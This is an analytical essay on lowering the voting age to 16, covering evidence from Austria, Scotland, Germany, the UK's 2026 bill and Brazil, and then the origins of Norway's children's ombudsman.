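Researchers know much less about which parties 16- and 17-year-olds choose than about how many of them vote. Gelles points out that the youngest voters attracted attention in 2008, but analysts of later elections generally grouped them with everyone under 30. Some evidence supports the fear that young people would vote for radical parties. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that young Austrians were the age group most likely to choose protest parties such as those of the radical right. This is compatible with their own finding on how well teenagers' votes match their views, because their measure counts a far-right vote by a teenager with far-right views as a good choice.

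Sylvia Kritzinger, who co-wrote that study, told Euronews (2018) that among 16- to 25-year-olds, women tended to vote for the center-left and men for the center-right. Euronews added that little data existed on the subject.

High turnout among 16-year-olds did not prevent low turnout among young people in general. In the 2013 national election, overall turnout fell to 74.9 percent, then a record low. *Almost an Earthquake*, an account of that election, reports that turnout was especially low among the young, many of whom had been eligible to vote in 2008 at 16 or 17. Corruption scandals had discouraged voters of all ages, so the fall does not disprove that voting early builds a habit of voting, but it gives no sign of a strong effect.

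The far-right Freedom Party came first in a national election for the first time in September 2024, with about 29 percent of the vote. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds could not have contributed much to that result. If they cast 3 percent of all votes and supported the party at a rate 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, they would have added only 0.6 points to its total. It is hard to tell whether they favored the party at all from exit polls that report a single figure for voters under 30 or 35, because 16- and 17-year-olds are only a small part of that group.

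## Voting at sixteen in Scotland

Scotland lowered its voting age in stages, whereas Austria lowered it for every election at once. Sixteen-year-olds could vote in the independence referendum of September 2014, and a 2015 Act let them vote in elections to the Scottish Parliament and local councils. As in Austria, nobody can override a young person's vote. The voting age for the UK Parliament is still 18, though a bill now before Parliament would lower it.

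### From one referendum to every Scottish election

The Scottish National Party, which governed Scotland and wanted independence, had supported votes at 16 for years. In 2010 Scotland let 16-year-olds vote in trial elections for two health boards. In 2012 the UK government agreed to a referendum on independence and left the Scottish Parliament to decide who could vote. In 2013 the parliament set the voting age at 16, despite Conservative opposition.

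Opponents suspected that the SNP wanted younger voters because it expected them to choose independence. That would have been a risky strategy, because in a 2013 University of Edinburgh survey of 14- to 17-year-olds, about 60 percent opposed independence and about 21 percent favored it. In a poll taken after the vote, 71 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted for independence, but the pollsters interviewed only 14 people of that age. The youngest voters could not have changed the result, because only about 110,000 of them registered and independence lost by some 384,000 votes. These figures don't show what the SNP hoped for, but the party had adopted the policy long before the referendum.

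Ruth Davidson, then leader of the Scottish Conservatives, had opposed lowering the voting age. After the referendum she said that young people's part in the campaign had changed her mind. Her side had won, so votes at 16 no longer looked like a way to break up the United Kingdom, which may have made her easier to persuade.

A cross-party commission then recommended giving the Scottish Parliament power over its own voting age in time for the 2016 election. Westminster transferred the power, and in June 2015 the Scottish Parliament passed the Scottish Elections (Reduction of Voting Age) Act unanimously. Under a later law, the Scottish Parliament can change who may vote in its elections only if two-thirds of its members agree, so a narrow majority could not raise the age again, although Westminster still could.

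The public also seems to have changed its mind. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed the lower voting age before the reform, and up to 60 percent supported it afterward. The young voters may have impressed some people, and others may have got used to the law.

### Claimed turnout in 2014

The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, commissioned a survey after the referendum. Seventy-five percent of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds, 72 percent of 25- to 34-year-olds, 85 percent of 35- to 54-year-olds and 92 percent of people 55 and over. Almost all the 16- and 17-year-olds who reported voting said they would vote again.

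The gap of 21 percentage points between the two youngest groups in Scotland is much larger than the 8 points in Vienna. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because the Scottish figures extend to age 24 and the Viennese ones stop at 20. The Scottish figures are also self-reported, while the Viennese ones come from official lists. But false claims of having voted could explain the whole Scottish gap only if they were far more common among 16- and 17-year-olds than among people slightly older.

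The survey is a poor guide to ordinary elections. About 85 percent of registered voters took part in the referendum, far more than in any recent election to the Scottish Parliament. The question was simple, the stakes were high and the campaign lasted for months. Sixteen-year-olds could still lose interest once the excitement had passed.

### Turnout seven years later

For *Longer-Term Effects of Voting at Age 16* (2025), Eichhorn and Huebner surveyed 863 people in Scotland aged 16 to 31 online in the three weeks after the Scottish Parliament election of May 2021. They used each person's month and year of birth to work out the first election or referendum in which that person could have voted. At that first opportunity, 453 respondents had been 16 or 17, and 410 had been 18 or older.

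The second group combined people who came of age before the reform with 128 younger people who turned 16 after it but had no Scottish election to vote in until they were 18 or 19. This mixture gave the researchers some chance of separating the effect of early eligibility from that of belonging to a particular generation.

The odds of having voted in 2021 were about twice as high for people first eligible at 16 or 17, an odds ratio of 2.01. The odds of voting are the number of people who vote divided by the number who do not. If *p*₁ is the share who vote in one group and *p*₀ the share in the other, the odds ratio is

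[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

An odds ratio of 2 is a substantial difference, but it does not mean that twice as many people vote. If 60 of every 100 people in a group vote, their odds of voting are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Doubling the odds to 3 raises the number of voters to 75 in every 100. If 80 of every 100 vote to begin with, doubling the odds raises the number to about 89.

The ratio of 2.01 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, region, parents' social class, political education at school and recent conversations about politics with family and friends. To check whether the first-time voting boost explained the result, Eichhorn and Huebner repeated the analysis without anyone who was 16 or 17 in 2021, and the ratio fell only slightly, to 1.96. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about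 1.2 to 3.3.

Without adjusting for schooling and conversations about politics, the ratio is 1.62, which may be the fairer estimate. The survey asked about conversations in the previous three months, which for most respondents over 18 was years after their first chance to vote. Voting early may have made them more interested in elections and so more likely to talk about politics, and adjusting for a possible result of early eligibility can distort the estimate of its effect. A ratio of 1.62 would raise turnout of 60 percent to about 71 percent instead of 75.

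### How far the Scottish result can be trusted

The main weakness is that age in 2021 largely determined which group a person was in. Almost everyone aged 20 to 23 had first been eligible at 16 or 17, while almost everyone aged 18 or 19, and everyone aged 25 or over, had waited until at least 18. The sample contained many people of the same age from both groups only at about 24. The model therefore had to estimate how turnout normally changes with age and attribute the remaining difference to early eligibility. If people in their early twenties had some other reason to vote in 2021, its influence could have been counted as an effect of the voting age.

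The referendum is the most obvious such reason. People in their early twenties in 2021 had been at secondary school during the campaign, and even those too young to vote would have heard their families and teachers argue about independence. But the early group did not include everyone whose first chance to vote was the referendum, since 85 such people in the sample were already 18 or older at the time. In both groups, turnout in 2021 was relatively high among people whose first chance to vote had been the referendum, and lowest among those who had started with a local election. An exciting first vote may therefore matter as much as the voter's age.

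The referendum is also a less convincing explanation because the two groups did not differ significantly in how many other political activities they had taken part in (odds ratio 1.08). Eichhorn and Huebner asked respondents whether they had ever signed a petition, bought or boycotted a product for political reasons, contacted a politician or official, or joined a demonstration. If the referendum had simply made this generation more political, its members should also have protested and petitioned more. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, but the pattern fits Franklin's theory better, since 16-year-olds could already sign petitions before the voting age was lowered.

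The same finding is disappointing for anyone who hoped the vote would make young people more politically active in general. Discussing political issues in class may have mattered more. Respondents who remembered doing so reported more of the four activities, though they were not significantly more likely to have voted.

The turnout figures are probably too high because they rely on respondents' own reports of whether they voted. Eichhorn and Huebner saw no reason to think that one group exaggerated more than the other, which would have biased the comparison. They also surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone who voted at 16 kept voting. The Scottish Government, which had introduced the reform, paid for the data collection.

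The corrected Austrian study found no lasting effect. It had a better method for isolating the effect of eligibility, but its sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The Scottish study makes a habit effect more plausible but does not establish it. The Electoral Reform Society nevertheless said in February 2026 that research had found the effect in Austria, Scotland and Germany.

### The class gap

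Young people from poorer homes were much less likely to vote, whatever their age at their first election. Eichhorn and Huebner asked respondents what job the main earner in their household had when they were 16. The children of unskilled workers and of parents without work had 0.37 times the odds of voting that the children of managers and professionals had. If 80% of the managers' and professionals' children voted, about 60% of the other group would.

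The Electoral Reform Society cites evidence that, just after the reform, class differences in participation were smaller among young Scots than among young people elsewhere in the United Kingdom. A class gap still remained in Scotland in 2021. If 16-year-olds vote because parents and friends encourage them, those with politically active families will benefit most, just as academic pupils in Austria benefit most from election lessons.

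### Losing the vote at seventeen

Scotland lowered the voting age for only some elections, so many young people gained the vote and then lost it. The table shows how this affected a Scot born in August 1998.

| Vote | Age | Could this person vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence referendum, September 2014 | 16 | Yes |
| UK general election, May 2015 | 16 | No |
| Scottish Parliament election, May 2016 | 17 | Yes |
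| Referendum on leaving the European Union, June 2016 | 17 | No |
| Local elections, May 2017 | 18 | Yes |

In May 2016 a 17-year-old in Scotland could vote in the Scottish Parliament election, but in June the same person was too young to vote in the EU referendum, which would affect the rest of his or her life. Nothing about the person's judgment explains the difference. The first vote open to 16-year-olds in Scotland was on whether the country should become independent. This makes it hard to defend the split by arguing that the stakes differ and that local or regional elections are a sensible place to start.

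German researchers studied how this experience affects young people's attitudes. In the state of Schleswig-Holstein, 16- and 17-year-olds could vote in the state election of May 2017, but the voting age for the national election that September was 18. Almost half of the 16- and 17-year-olds who had voted in May said they intended to vote in September, and most of them did not realize they would be too young.

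The researchers took names and birth dates from population registers and surveyed people who had been 15 to 18 at the state election. They surveyed them after that election, after the national election, and after the municipal elections of May 2018, when the voting age was again 16. They mainly compared two groups who had first become eligible to vote in the state election. One group had turned 18 by September and the other had not. The researchers compared how each group's answers changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. The effects of events that influenced both groups equally, such as the national campaign, should then cancel out.

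Losing the vote made young people less confident that the political system would respond to them, by an average of 0.19 points relative to the other group. That is about two-thirds of the usual gap between young people on the academic track and their peers. Satisfaction with democracy also fell, by 0.14 points. Losing the vote did not detectably affect their interest in politics or their belief that they could understand and take part in it.

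The 18-year-olds had just taken part in a national election, which might have raised their confidence and widened the gap. The researchers therefore also used teenagers who had been too young for both elections as a comparison group, and found much the same result. They had no surveys from before the state election, so they could not check directly that the groups' attitudes had been moving in parallel before then.

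A year after the state election, young people who had lost the vote and then regained it for the municipal elections were still less confident that politicians would listen to them, by 0.14 points, but their satisfaction with democracy was no longer significantly lower. The data were insufficient to determine whether the experience also made them less likely to vote later.

The researchers advised governments to choose one voting age for all elections. In practice this means 16, since a place that has lowered its voting age is unlikely to raise it. Eichhorn and Huebner also recommend a single age, because a Scot who has no Scottish election at 16 or 17 cannot vote before 18, as happened to the 128 younger people in their survey.

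A country that followed this advice and insisted on changing every election at once might have to wait much longer for a majority. Scotland's referendum let opponents watch 16-year-olds vote before deciding about other elections, and the Scottish Conservatives changed their position afterward. The German results suggest that a trial should be short and that officials should warn young voters when their next election will exclude them.

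### The UK bill

The Labour Party promised votes at 16 in its manifesto for the 2024 general election, which it won. The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill in the House of Commons on February 12, 2026, and carried it over into the new parliamentary session in May. The Commons passed the bill in its final vote on September 2 (Ayes and Noes, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). The House of Lords debated the bill's principles on September 14 and sent it to committee for clause-by-clause examination.

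The third day of committee was November 24, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). The Bill was still not law at the end of that month. After committee, the Lords can amend it again at report stage and third reading. The two Houses must then agree on a final text before the king gives formal approval.

The Bill would set the voting age at 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14, according to the government's policy paper *Votes at 16* (2026). Scotland and Wales already let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in their own elections, and officials would add those on the Scottish and Welsh registers to the UK register without a new application. The names of people under 16 would not appear on any public version of the register. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds could also donate to political parties. The Bill would bar some young offenders from voting, as existing law bars adult prisoners.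 Baroness Lister proposed an amendment to make clear that the ban would not apply to children in secure children's homes.

The government gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that its decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives, so it is "only right and fair" for them to have a vote. The second is that starting to vote early will lay the foundations for lifelong participation. The second reason depends on the habit effect, for which the evidence is mixed. The first, like Holt's case for children's votes, does not justify setting the age at 16 rather than 12. The government would need evidence about young people's abilities to justify that choice, such as the findings of Icenogle and colleagues on unhurried reasoning.

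The Electoral Reform Society also argues that lowering the voting age would help young people register. Only about 60 percent of 18- and 19-year-olds are on the register, compared with 96 percent of people aged 65 and over. Many 18-year-olds have just moved away from home, whereas schools and parents can help a 16-year-old to register. The argument is plausible, but it supports registering people while they are at school as much as letting them vote at that age, and the Bill would do both.

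Llewelyn (2026), in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to 16*, reported that critics in the Lords debate accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise." Gerrymandering normally means drawing electoral boundaries to favor one party, but here it means adding voters whom the government expects to support it. Opponents had made a similar accusation against the SNP in 2013.

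Labour may well expect to gain, but 16- and 17-year-olds would make up only about 3 percent of the electorate. As in Austria, even strong support from them would add less than a percentage point to the party's national share. Those votes could decide a few close constituencies, though no party can count on young voters to stay loyal. The charge also concerns Labour's motive, but a reform that benefits a party can still be justified on other grounds, and opponents who expect to lose seats have a partisan motive too.

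UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a proposal by Lord Udny-Lister to keep the voting age at 18 for elections to the Commons, so that it would match the minimum age for candidates. But Britain managed without such a match from 1970, when people could first vote at 18, until 2006, when Parliament lowered the minimum age for candidates from 21. Opponents also argue that treating 16-year-olds as adults in elections would weaken the laws that protect them as minors.

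Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed replacing 16 with 17 to make ministers explain why they had chosen 16, a question that any age limit raises. One answer is that Scotland and Wales already use 16, so choosing 17 would preserve the difference in voting ages that frustrates young voters. Franklin's theory also supports the lower age.

Lord Udny-Lister also proposed a referendum on the change within two years of the Bill becoming law. His amendment does not specify what would happen if voters rejected the lower age, and it would let ministers decide, with Parliament's approval, whether 16- and 17-year-olds could vote in the referendum. A referendum would let the public decide who can vote, but the result could depend on when it was held. Scottish voters would probably have rejected the lower age before the reform, but might well have approved it some years later.

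Lord Frost wanted a single set of voter eligibility rules for almost all elections in the United Kingdom. This would end the inconsistency that the German researchers warned about, but it would take the decision away from the parliaments in Edinburgh and Cardiff. If the Bill passes as the government wrote it, the voting age will be the same everywhere and those parliaments will keep their powers.

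## Optional voting at sixteen in Brazil

Brazil gave 16-year-olds the vote in 1988, almost twenty years before Austria lowered its national voting age. Ataídes explains in *Se liga, 16!*, published in the journal of a regional electoral court, that Article 14 of the Constitution makes registration and voting optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18. Article 14 requires neither a test of understanding nor a parent's permission. It applies to all elections and referendums, so young Brazilians who can vote in one election are not too young to vote in the next, as many young Scots are.

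Voting in Brazil is optional at 16 and 17 but compulsory from 18 to 70 for everyone who can read and write. In Austria and Scotland, it is optional for adults too. Of the three countries' laws, Brazil's comes closest to Holt's idea of optional rights, since it lets young people take on an adult duty early if they choose. In 2011 the fine for missing an election without an accepted excuse was at most about two US dollars. People who miss three in a row without an excuse face more serious penalties, such as losing access to passports and public jobs.

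Young voters must register first, which 15-year-olds may do if they will turn 16 by the day of the first round. Registration closes in early May and general elections take place in October, so a teenager who becomes interested during the campaign is too late to register. In Germany, being able to vote led teenagers to talk more about politics during the last week of a campaign.

### The Constituent Assembly

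A military dictatorship ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985. Voting at 16 already had some support by the time an assembly met in 1987 and 1988 to write the new constitution. The left-wing Workers' Party had demanded it, along with votes for illiterate people and lower-ranking soldiers.

Ataídes describes two objections that Assembly members raised in 1987. One came from João Agripino, who thought 16-year-olds were ready to vote, but only if they also became fully liable under civil and criminal law. He argued that anyone fit to choose a government was fit to answer for a crime. Holt had also wanted young people to take legal responsibility for their acts, so on this point Agripino was closer to him than the students who campaigned for the vote were. The Assembly did not accept Agripino's condition, and the Constitution kept the age of criminal responsibility at 18.

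Anna Maria Rattes wanted to keep the voting age at 18. She said that supporters of the change were thinking of teenagers in the big cities, while young people in the interior could not choose freely because of vote manipulation. She added that many adults could not either. This weakens her case for 18, because if adults are manipulated too, the ballot needs protection and waiting two more years may not help.

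Supporters replied that young people were mature enough and had earned a say. Edmilson Valentim, a Communist who had entered Congress at 24 as its youngest deputy, repeats this argument in a memoir, *Voto aos 16* (2008). He cites young people's part in resisting the dictatorship and in the campaign for direct presidential elections. He also mentions the 1992 protests against President Fernando Collor, which came too late to influence the Assembly.

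Hermes Zaneti, a deputy from Rio Grande do Sul who had led a teachers' union, wrote the amendment. National unions of secondary and university students and the Union of Socialist Youth lobbied for it. On March 2, 1988, young people packed the Assembly and called for "votes at 16," and members passed the amendment by 355 votes to 98, with 38 abstentions, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news outlet.

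Young Brazilians therefore have a stronger claim to have won this right themselves than young Austrians, who gained it through a bargain between two governing parties. But most of those who credit them are former campaigners, allies such as Valentim, or leaders of the same student unions. The majority of more than three to one also suggests that many members needed little persuading. The development magazine D+C links Latin America's early adoption of votes at 16 to the end of dictatorships in the region. That explanation fits Brazil, where the Assembly was rebuilding the whole political system and could widen the electorate without reopening a settled law. Valentim's account is about democracy and the student movement, and shows no obvious influence from American theories of children's liberation.

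### How many register

The *Los Angeles Times*, in *The World* (1988), reported that the change would add about 10 million voters, an estimate of how many people could register. The student unions began a registration drive in 1989 under the slogan "Se liga, 16!" (roughly, "Tune in, 16!"), and by 1990 just over 2 million 16- and 17-year-olds had registered.

In 2018, 1,400,617 Brazilians aged 16 and 17 were registered to vote in the general election. By 2022 the number had risen 51 percent, to 2,116,781. The electoral court had run a campaign shortly before registration closed, and musicians including Anitta and Gilberto Gil had urged young people to sign up, according to Brasil de Fato (2022). For the 2026 election the number fell 22.8 percent, to about 1.6 million. The population of that age had shrunk by only 5.6 percent, as Bahia Notícias reports in *Número de eleitores de 16 e 17 anos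 cai 22,8% desde 2022*. About 34 percent of people aged 16 and 17 had registered in 2022, compared with about 28 percent in 2026.

Ataídes gives a share of 29.5 percent for 2018, higher than in 2026, but the 2018 figure is probably wrong. It implies that Brazil had about 4.7 million people aged 16 and 17 that year, while the 2022 figures imply about 6.2 million, and the age group cannot have grown by almost a third in four years. If it was about the same size in both years, the 2018 share was nearer 23 percent. The 2026 figure would then be a partial return to normal after an unusual year.

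The electoral court attributed part of the 2022 rise to the campaigns. But it campaigned again before the 2026 election, this time with UNICEF, and registration fell. The 2022 contest between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the sitting president, Jair Bolsonaro, was exceptionally bitter, which may have drawn in young people whom advertisements would not have reached. Registering was also easier during the pandemic, when people could do it entirely online. A volunteer who helps residents of poor districts in Curitiba register told Brasil de Fato that residents now have to give biometric data in person, and that the fare deters some of them. Because these changes happened at about the same time, it is impossible to tell from the national totals how much each mattered.

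Brazil holds municipal elections in the even years between general elections. The number of 16- and 17-year-olds registered for them rose 78 percent, from 1,030,563 in 2020 to 1,836,081 in 2024, according to IHU (2024), the news site of a Brazilian university institute. The electoral court avoids comparing these totals with those for general elections, because Brasília, the island of Fernando de Noronha and Brazilians abroad do not take part in municipal ones. The 2020 total may have been unusually low, because the pandemic began shortly before registration closed. Still, the rise in 2024 shows that registration can grow strongly even when people have to appear in person.

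### Turnout among the registered

Imirante's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that 88.02 percent of registered 16- and 17-year-olds voted in the second round of the 2026 election, more than in any of the previous three general elections. The figure is accurate, but it leaves out everyone who never registered. The share of the whole age group that voted is

(registered ÷ population) × (voters ÷ registered).

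About 1.6 million people registered and 88 percent of them voted, or roughly 1.4 million. Official population projections imply that Brazil had about 5.8 million people of that age, so only about a quarter of the age group voted.

The two measures moved in opposite directions between the first rounds of 2022 and 2026. The 2022 turnout figures come from Bahia Notícias, and the 2026 figures come from Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Voto de idosos cresce e marca participação histórica nas urnas* (2026).

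| Ages 16 and 17, first round | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered, per 100 people | 34 | 28 |
| Turnout among the registered | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Voters, per 100 people | 28 | 24 |

Turnout among registered young people rose by more than four percentage points, while the share of all young people who voted fell by about four. One likely reason is that the extra people who registered in 2022 were less committed to voting than those who would have registered anyway, so turnout rose when fewer signed up.

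The same problem affects comparisons between ages. In the second round of 2026, 89.33 percent of registered 16-year-olds voted, the highest rate of any age group, compared with 86.47 percent of registered 18-year-olds, according to *Comparecimento de eleitores com voto facultativo aumenta* (Rechmann, 2026). These rates don't show that teenagers vote more when voting is optional, because 16-year-olds register by choice and the register of 18-year-olds includes people who signed up only because they had to.

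Brazil's 88 percent turnout is not directly comparable with Vienna's 64.2 percent in 2010, because the Viennese lists cover all citizens of that age, while Brazil's include only those who chose to register. Measured in the same way, Brazil's participation is less than half of Vienna's.

Turnout among registered Brazilians keeps falling after 18, to 80.5 percent at 19 and 75.2 percent at ages 21 to 24, even though voting is compulsory. Franklin's argument that young adults stop voting when they leave home may apply here too. Brazilians have to vote in person where they are registered, and 41 percent of the residents who officially excused their absence in 2006 were living in a different state.

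Lula would have won the 2022 election without the votes of 16- and 17-year-olds. He beat Bolsonaro by about 2.1 million votes, and fewer than 1.9 million people of that age voted. Some politicians still credit them with deciding the election. Nádia Garcia, the Workers' Party's youth secretary, told Brasil de Fato that the two million or so young people who registered roughly matched Lula's lead.

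### Who registers

Girls use the right more than boys do. In 2022 about 56 percent of voters aged 16 and 17 were female, judging by Brasil de Fato's averages. Women's longer lives cannot explain this gap among teenagers, though they largely explain why women outnumber men in the Brazilian electorate as a whole.

Differences by class and region are harder to establish, since electoral records do not show family income. Ataídes points out that a third of Brazilian households had no internet access in 2018, and that access was worse in the countryside. Together with the cost of travel, this suggests that poor and rural teenagers find it harder to register. But in a survey of relatively affluent São Paulo students in 2010, only 17.6 percent of the 16-year-olds had voted, compared with 23.7 percent of all Brazilians that age, which suggests that affluence alone does not lead teenagers to vote.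 The students were not a random sample of the city, so the survey is weak evidence about regions, though it counts against assuming that the richest places have the highest take-up.

How much low registration matters depends on the reason for it. Ataídes argues that a teenager who decides not to vote is also exercising the constitutional right, and Holt would have agreed. Many young Brazilians distrust the parties or prefer to work for a cause outside them, and Zaneti later described their attitude as disenchantment with political institutions, not apathy. But a teenager who wants to vote and cannot afford the trip to register has not chosen to abstain.

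Polling suggests that some young people are in that second group. In an August 2026 Datafolha poll, 48 percent of voters aged 16 to 24 said they would vote if it were not compulsory, well above the 28 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds who had registered. Part of the gap probably comes from people overstating their intentions, and most of those polled were 18 or older. But having to register may also keep out some who would vote if officials put them on the list automatically, as in Austria.

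### What compulsion adds at eighteen

Voting becomes compulsory on a person's eighteenth birthday, so researchers can use regression discontinuity here too, but people on both sides of the cutoff can vote and only the obligation changes.

In *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, De Leon and Rizzi (2013) used Brazil's voting-age rules to find out whether people who have to vote learn more about politics. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters would not bother to learn, since a single vote almost never decides a large election. The political scientist Arend Lijphart suggested in 1997 that compulsory voting could work as a form of civic education.

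The researchers surveyed 5,562 students in 109 São Paulo classrooms in the four days after the first round of the 2010 presidential election. The students attended three public high schools, a private course for university entrance exams, and the University of São Paulo. They took a quiz on the candidates' parties and policies and on which party was furthest to the right. The main analysis covered students aged from 16 years 9 months to 19 years 3 months.

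Some 17-year-olds vote and some 18-year-olds don't, so turning 18 raises the chance of voting without making it certain. To allow for this, de Leon and Rizzi in effect calculated

effect of voting = jump in quiz score at 18 ÷ jump in turnout at 18.

For example, if the obligation raised turnout by 27 percentage points and the average score by 2.7 points out of 100, voting would have raised the scores of people who voted only because they had to by an average of 10 points.

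Turnout rose by 27 percentage points in one version of the analysis and by 14 to 19 in others, but quiz scores hardly changed. In the version with the 27-point rise, the estimated effect of voting on quiz scores was 0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −9 to +10. The students did not follow the news or discuss politics significantly more, though one version suggested that they saw one or two more of the parties' television broadcasts. Results were similar for both sexes, for white and non-white students, and for those whose mothers had or had not been to college.

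The interval is wide enough that voting could have caused the whole difference of about 7 points between students who had voted and those who had not. The evidence on the obligation to vote is firmer. Multiplying the top of the interval by the jump in turnout gives about 2.6 points, so the obligation is unlikely to have raised the average score of all the students by more than that, which is at best a small gain in civic education.

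Other Brazilian findings are less discouraging. *The Consequences of Being Forced to Vote* (2012), an earlier paper by de Leon and Rizzi based on their own survey, reported that the obligation to vote made people considerably better informed. Separate research found that the obligation made young voters 10.4 percent more likely to watch *Jornal Nacional*, the country's main evening news program, but found no change at 70, when the duty ends. People can watch the news more often without learning from it, so this result is compatible with flat quiz scores. The 2012 finding is harder to reconcile with those scores, which is a reason not to treat the later result as settled.

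None of this tests whether people should be able to vote at 16, since the 17-year-olds in the survey already could. Evidence on gaining the right to vote is more encouraging. *Research Insights* (2021), from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that in 34 countries young people who had become eligible to vote were more engaged in politics. The German study found something similar. Perhaps the chance to vote encourages people who already have some interest in politics, while compulsory voting mainly brings in those who have little. De Leon and Rizzi's method measures only the second group, students who voted because they had to.

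The 7-point gap between voters and non-voters is also relevant to the fear that 16-year-olds will vote incompetently. If those who choose to vote tend to know more, optional registration excludes some of the least informed without giving officials the power to test anyone. But it also excludes people who can't afford the bus fare and well-informed teenagers who miss the May deadline.

### Maturity and trust across Latin America

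Brazil, Argentina, Ecuador and Nicaragua all let 16-year-olds vote. *Are 16-year-olds mature enough to vote?* (2025) combines surveys taken in these four countries between 2014 and 2023 into a single measure of political maturity. On average, 16- and 17-year-olds scored about as high as 18- and 19-year-olds and most older voters. Scores varied widely within every age group, which supports Holt's complaint about age lines, including one at 18. The surveys include young people who have not registered to vote, so the result does not depend on the self-selection that inflates Brazil's turnout figures.

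Researchers have also used surveys to study whether having the right to vote early affects people's attitudes to democracy later in life. In the Latin American countries with voting at 16, people who had the right at that age trusted parliaments and parties considerably more than people who first qualified when they were older, but were only slightly more satisfied with democracy.

This is limited evidence that the right itself builds trust, because Brazil changed the rule for everyone at once in 1988. Brazilians who could vote at 16 were all born after about 1971 and those who could not were born earlier, so comparing them also compares generations, one of which came of age under a dictatorship. Most Brazilians who could have voted at 16 also did not do so. In 2010 fewer than one in four 16-year-olds voted, so if the right does build trust in Brazil, it would have to do so largely among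 people who did not use it.

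## Children's ombudsmen

A children's ombudsman, called a commissioner in some countries, investigates and speaks on behalf of children of every age, including those too young to benefit from a voting age of 16. The office usually has no power to decide cases. Norway created the first national one in 1981. By 2013, more than 200 independent public bodies in over 70 countries did similar work, according to *Championing Children's Rights* (Sedletzki, 2013), a global study for UNICEF.

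### Norway's office

The idea of a children's ombudsman came from Swedish Save the Children, a charity that set up its own ombudsman in the 1970s and promoted the idea abroad during the International Year of the Child in 1979, according to the *Q & A* of the European Network of Ombudspersons for Children (ENOC). In 1975 Norway's Ministry of Justice appointed a committee to examine the law on parents and children and to consider whether children needed a public body of their own. Two years later the committee unanimously proposed a national ombudsman. The Act creating the office took effect in September 1981.

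Holt and Farson had published their books only a few years earlier, but the Norwegian government's *Children's Rights in a Changing World*, a speech to ombudsmen from other countries, traces the office to a growing awareness in the 1970s that children were especially vulnerable. This explanation fits the caretaker thesis better than Holt's demand for free choice, because vulnerability is a reason to protect children. A speech given decades later is weak evidence of what legislators thought, but the limits they put on the office suggest that they also prioritized protection.

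Norway's *Act establishing the Children's Ombudsman* (1981) is short. Together with the government's instructions, and as amended in 1998, it allows the ombudsman to:

- take up an issue at anyone's request or without a request;
- enter any public or private institution for children;
- obtain information from government authorities and those institutions, even if it is confidential;
- check whether Norwegian law and practice comply with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that almost every country has ratified;
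- propose laws and other measures;
- publish criticism and address it to anyone, including the press.

Norway's ombudsman cannot decide a case, set aside an official decision, or comment on how the law applies to a matter before the courts. The ombudsman must also refuse requests about conflicts between a child and the child's guardians, unless only part of the request concerns the conflict and refusing it would obviously neglect the child's interests. Sedletzki, citing a book by the first ombudsman, reports that this limit was a response to fears that the office would interfere in family life. Most similar offices elsewhere cannot handle family disputes either. If Cynthia Snyder, the fifteen-year-old who went to court in Washington State to leave her parents' home, had asked a Norwegian ombudsman for help, she would probably have received only an explanation and a referral.

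When an adult brings a case on a child's behalf, the ombudsman needs the child's permission to take it up and, depending on the child's age, a guardian's permission too. But the ombudsman may proceed without either if general considerations justify it.

### Flekkøy and her successors

The first ombudsman was Målfrid Grude Flekkøy, a psychologist who held the post from 1981 to 1989. One of her main goals was a society where nobody physically punished children, according to CRIN's *World's first children's ombudsperson dies, aged 76*.

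Flekkøy took telephone calls from children and traveled widely to meet them near their homes, according to a committee that evaluated the office (Norwegian Ministry of Children and Family Affairs, *Summary of the Committee's conclusions from the Norwegian Official Report*, 1995). Her successor, Trond-Viggo Torgersen, relied mainly on television. Children called in with questions or comments, and he gave general answers on the program *Straight Talk*.

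The committee thought that Norwegian children knew the office well. It noticed that many who got in touch did not seem to expect the ombudsman to solve a problem, and were just as ready to talk to any interested adult. Those who described a specific problem received a general answer. The committee warned that an ombudsman could in this way invite children to talk and then not follow up. Television reached far more children than Flekkøy could have met, but a child in trouble at home or school needs a private reply.

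The committee wanted future ombudsmen to focus on questions of principle and spend less time on individual cases. Hjermann (2020), Norway's ombudsman from 2004 to 2012, argues in *A Champion for Children* that the two kinds of work support each other. In his example, an ombudsman who receives reports of violence in a few families should alert the authorities at once, then find out whether the problem is common among similar families and, if so, press for a wider remedy such as advice for new parents.

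When a child complains, the office usually refers them to the right public authority, but it can sometimes do more. The Ombudsman for Children's *Annual Report* for 2005 describes how the office used the right to information to get deadlocked local cases moving.

Children can also turn to Norway's Parliamentary Ombud, a separate office that handles complaints about public administration. The office's *Information for children* invites complaints from children who were not heard in a decision about their health, their education or where they will live. Its examples include a long wait for an answer on whether a child can stay in Norway and an institution whose staff never let a child use a mobile phone.

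The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the group of experts that monitors the convention, considers these arrangements inadequate. In 2010 it asked Norway to create a formal way for the ombudsman to handle individual complaints. It later repeated the request and suggested that the country's human rights institution could handle the complaints instead, according to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *Children*.

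### Sweden, England and Scotland

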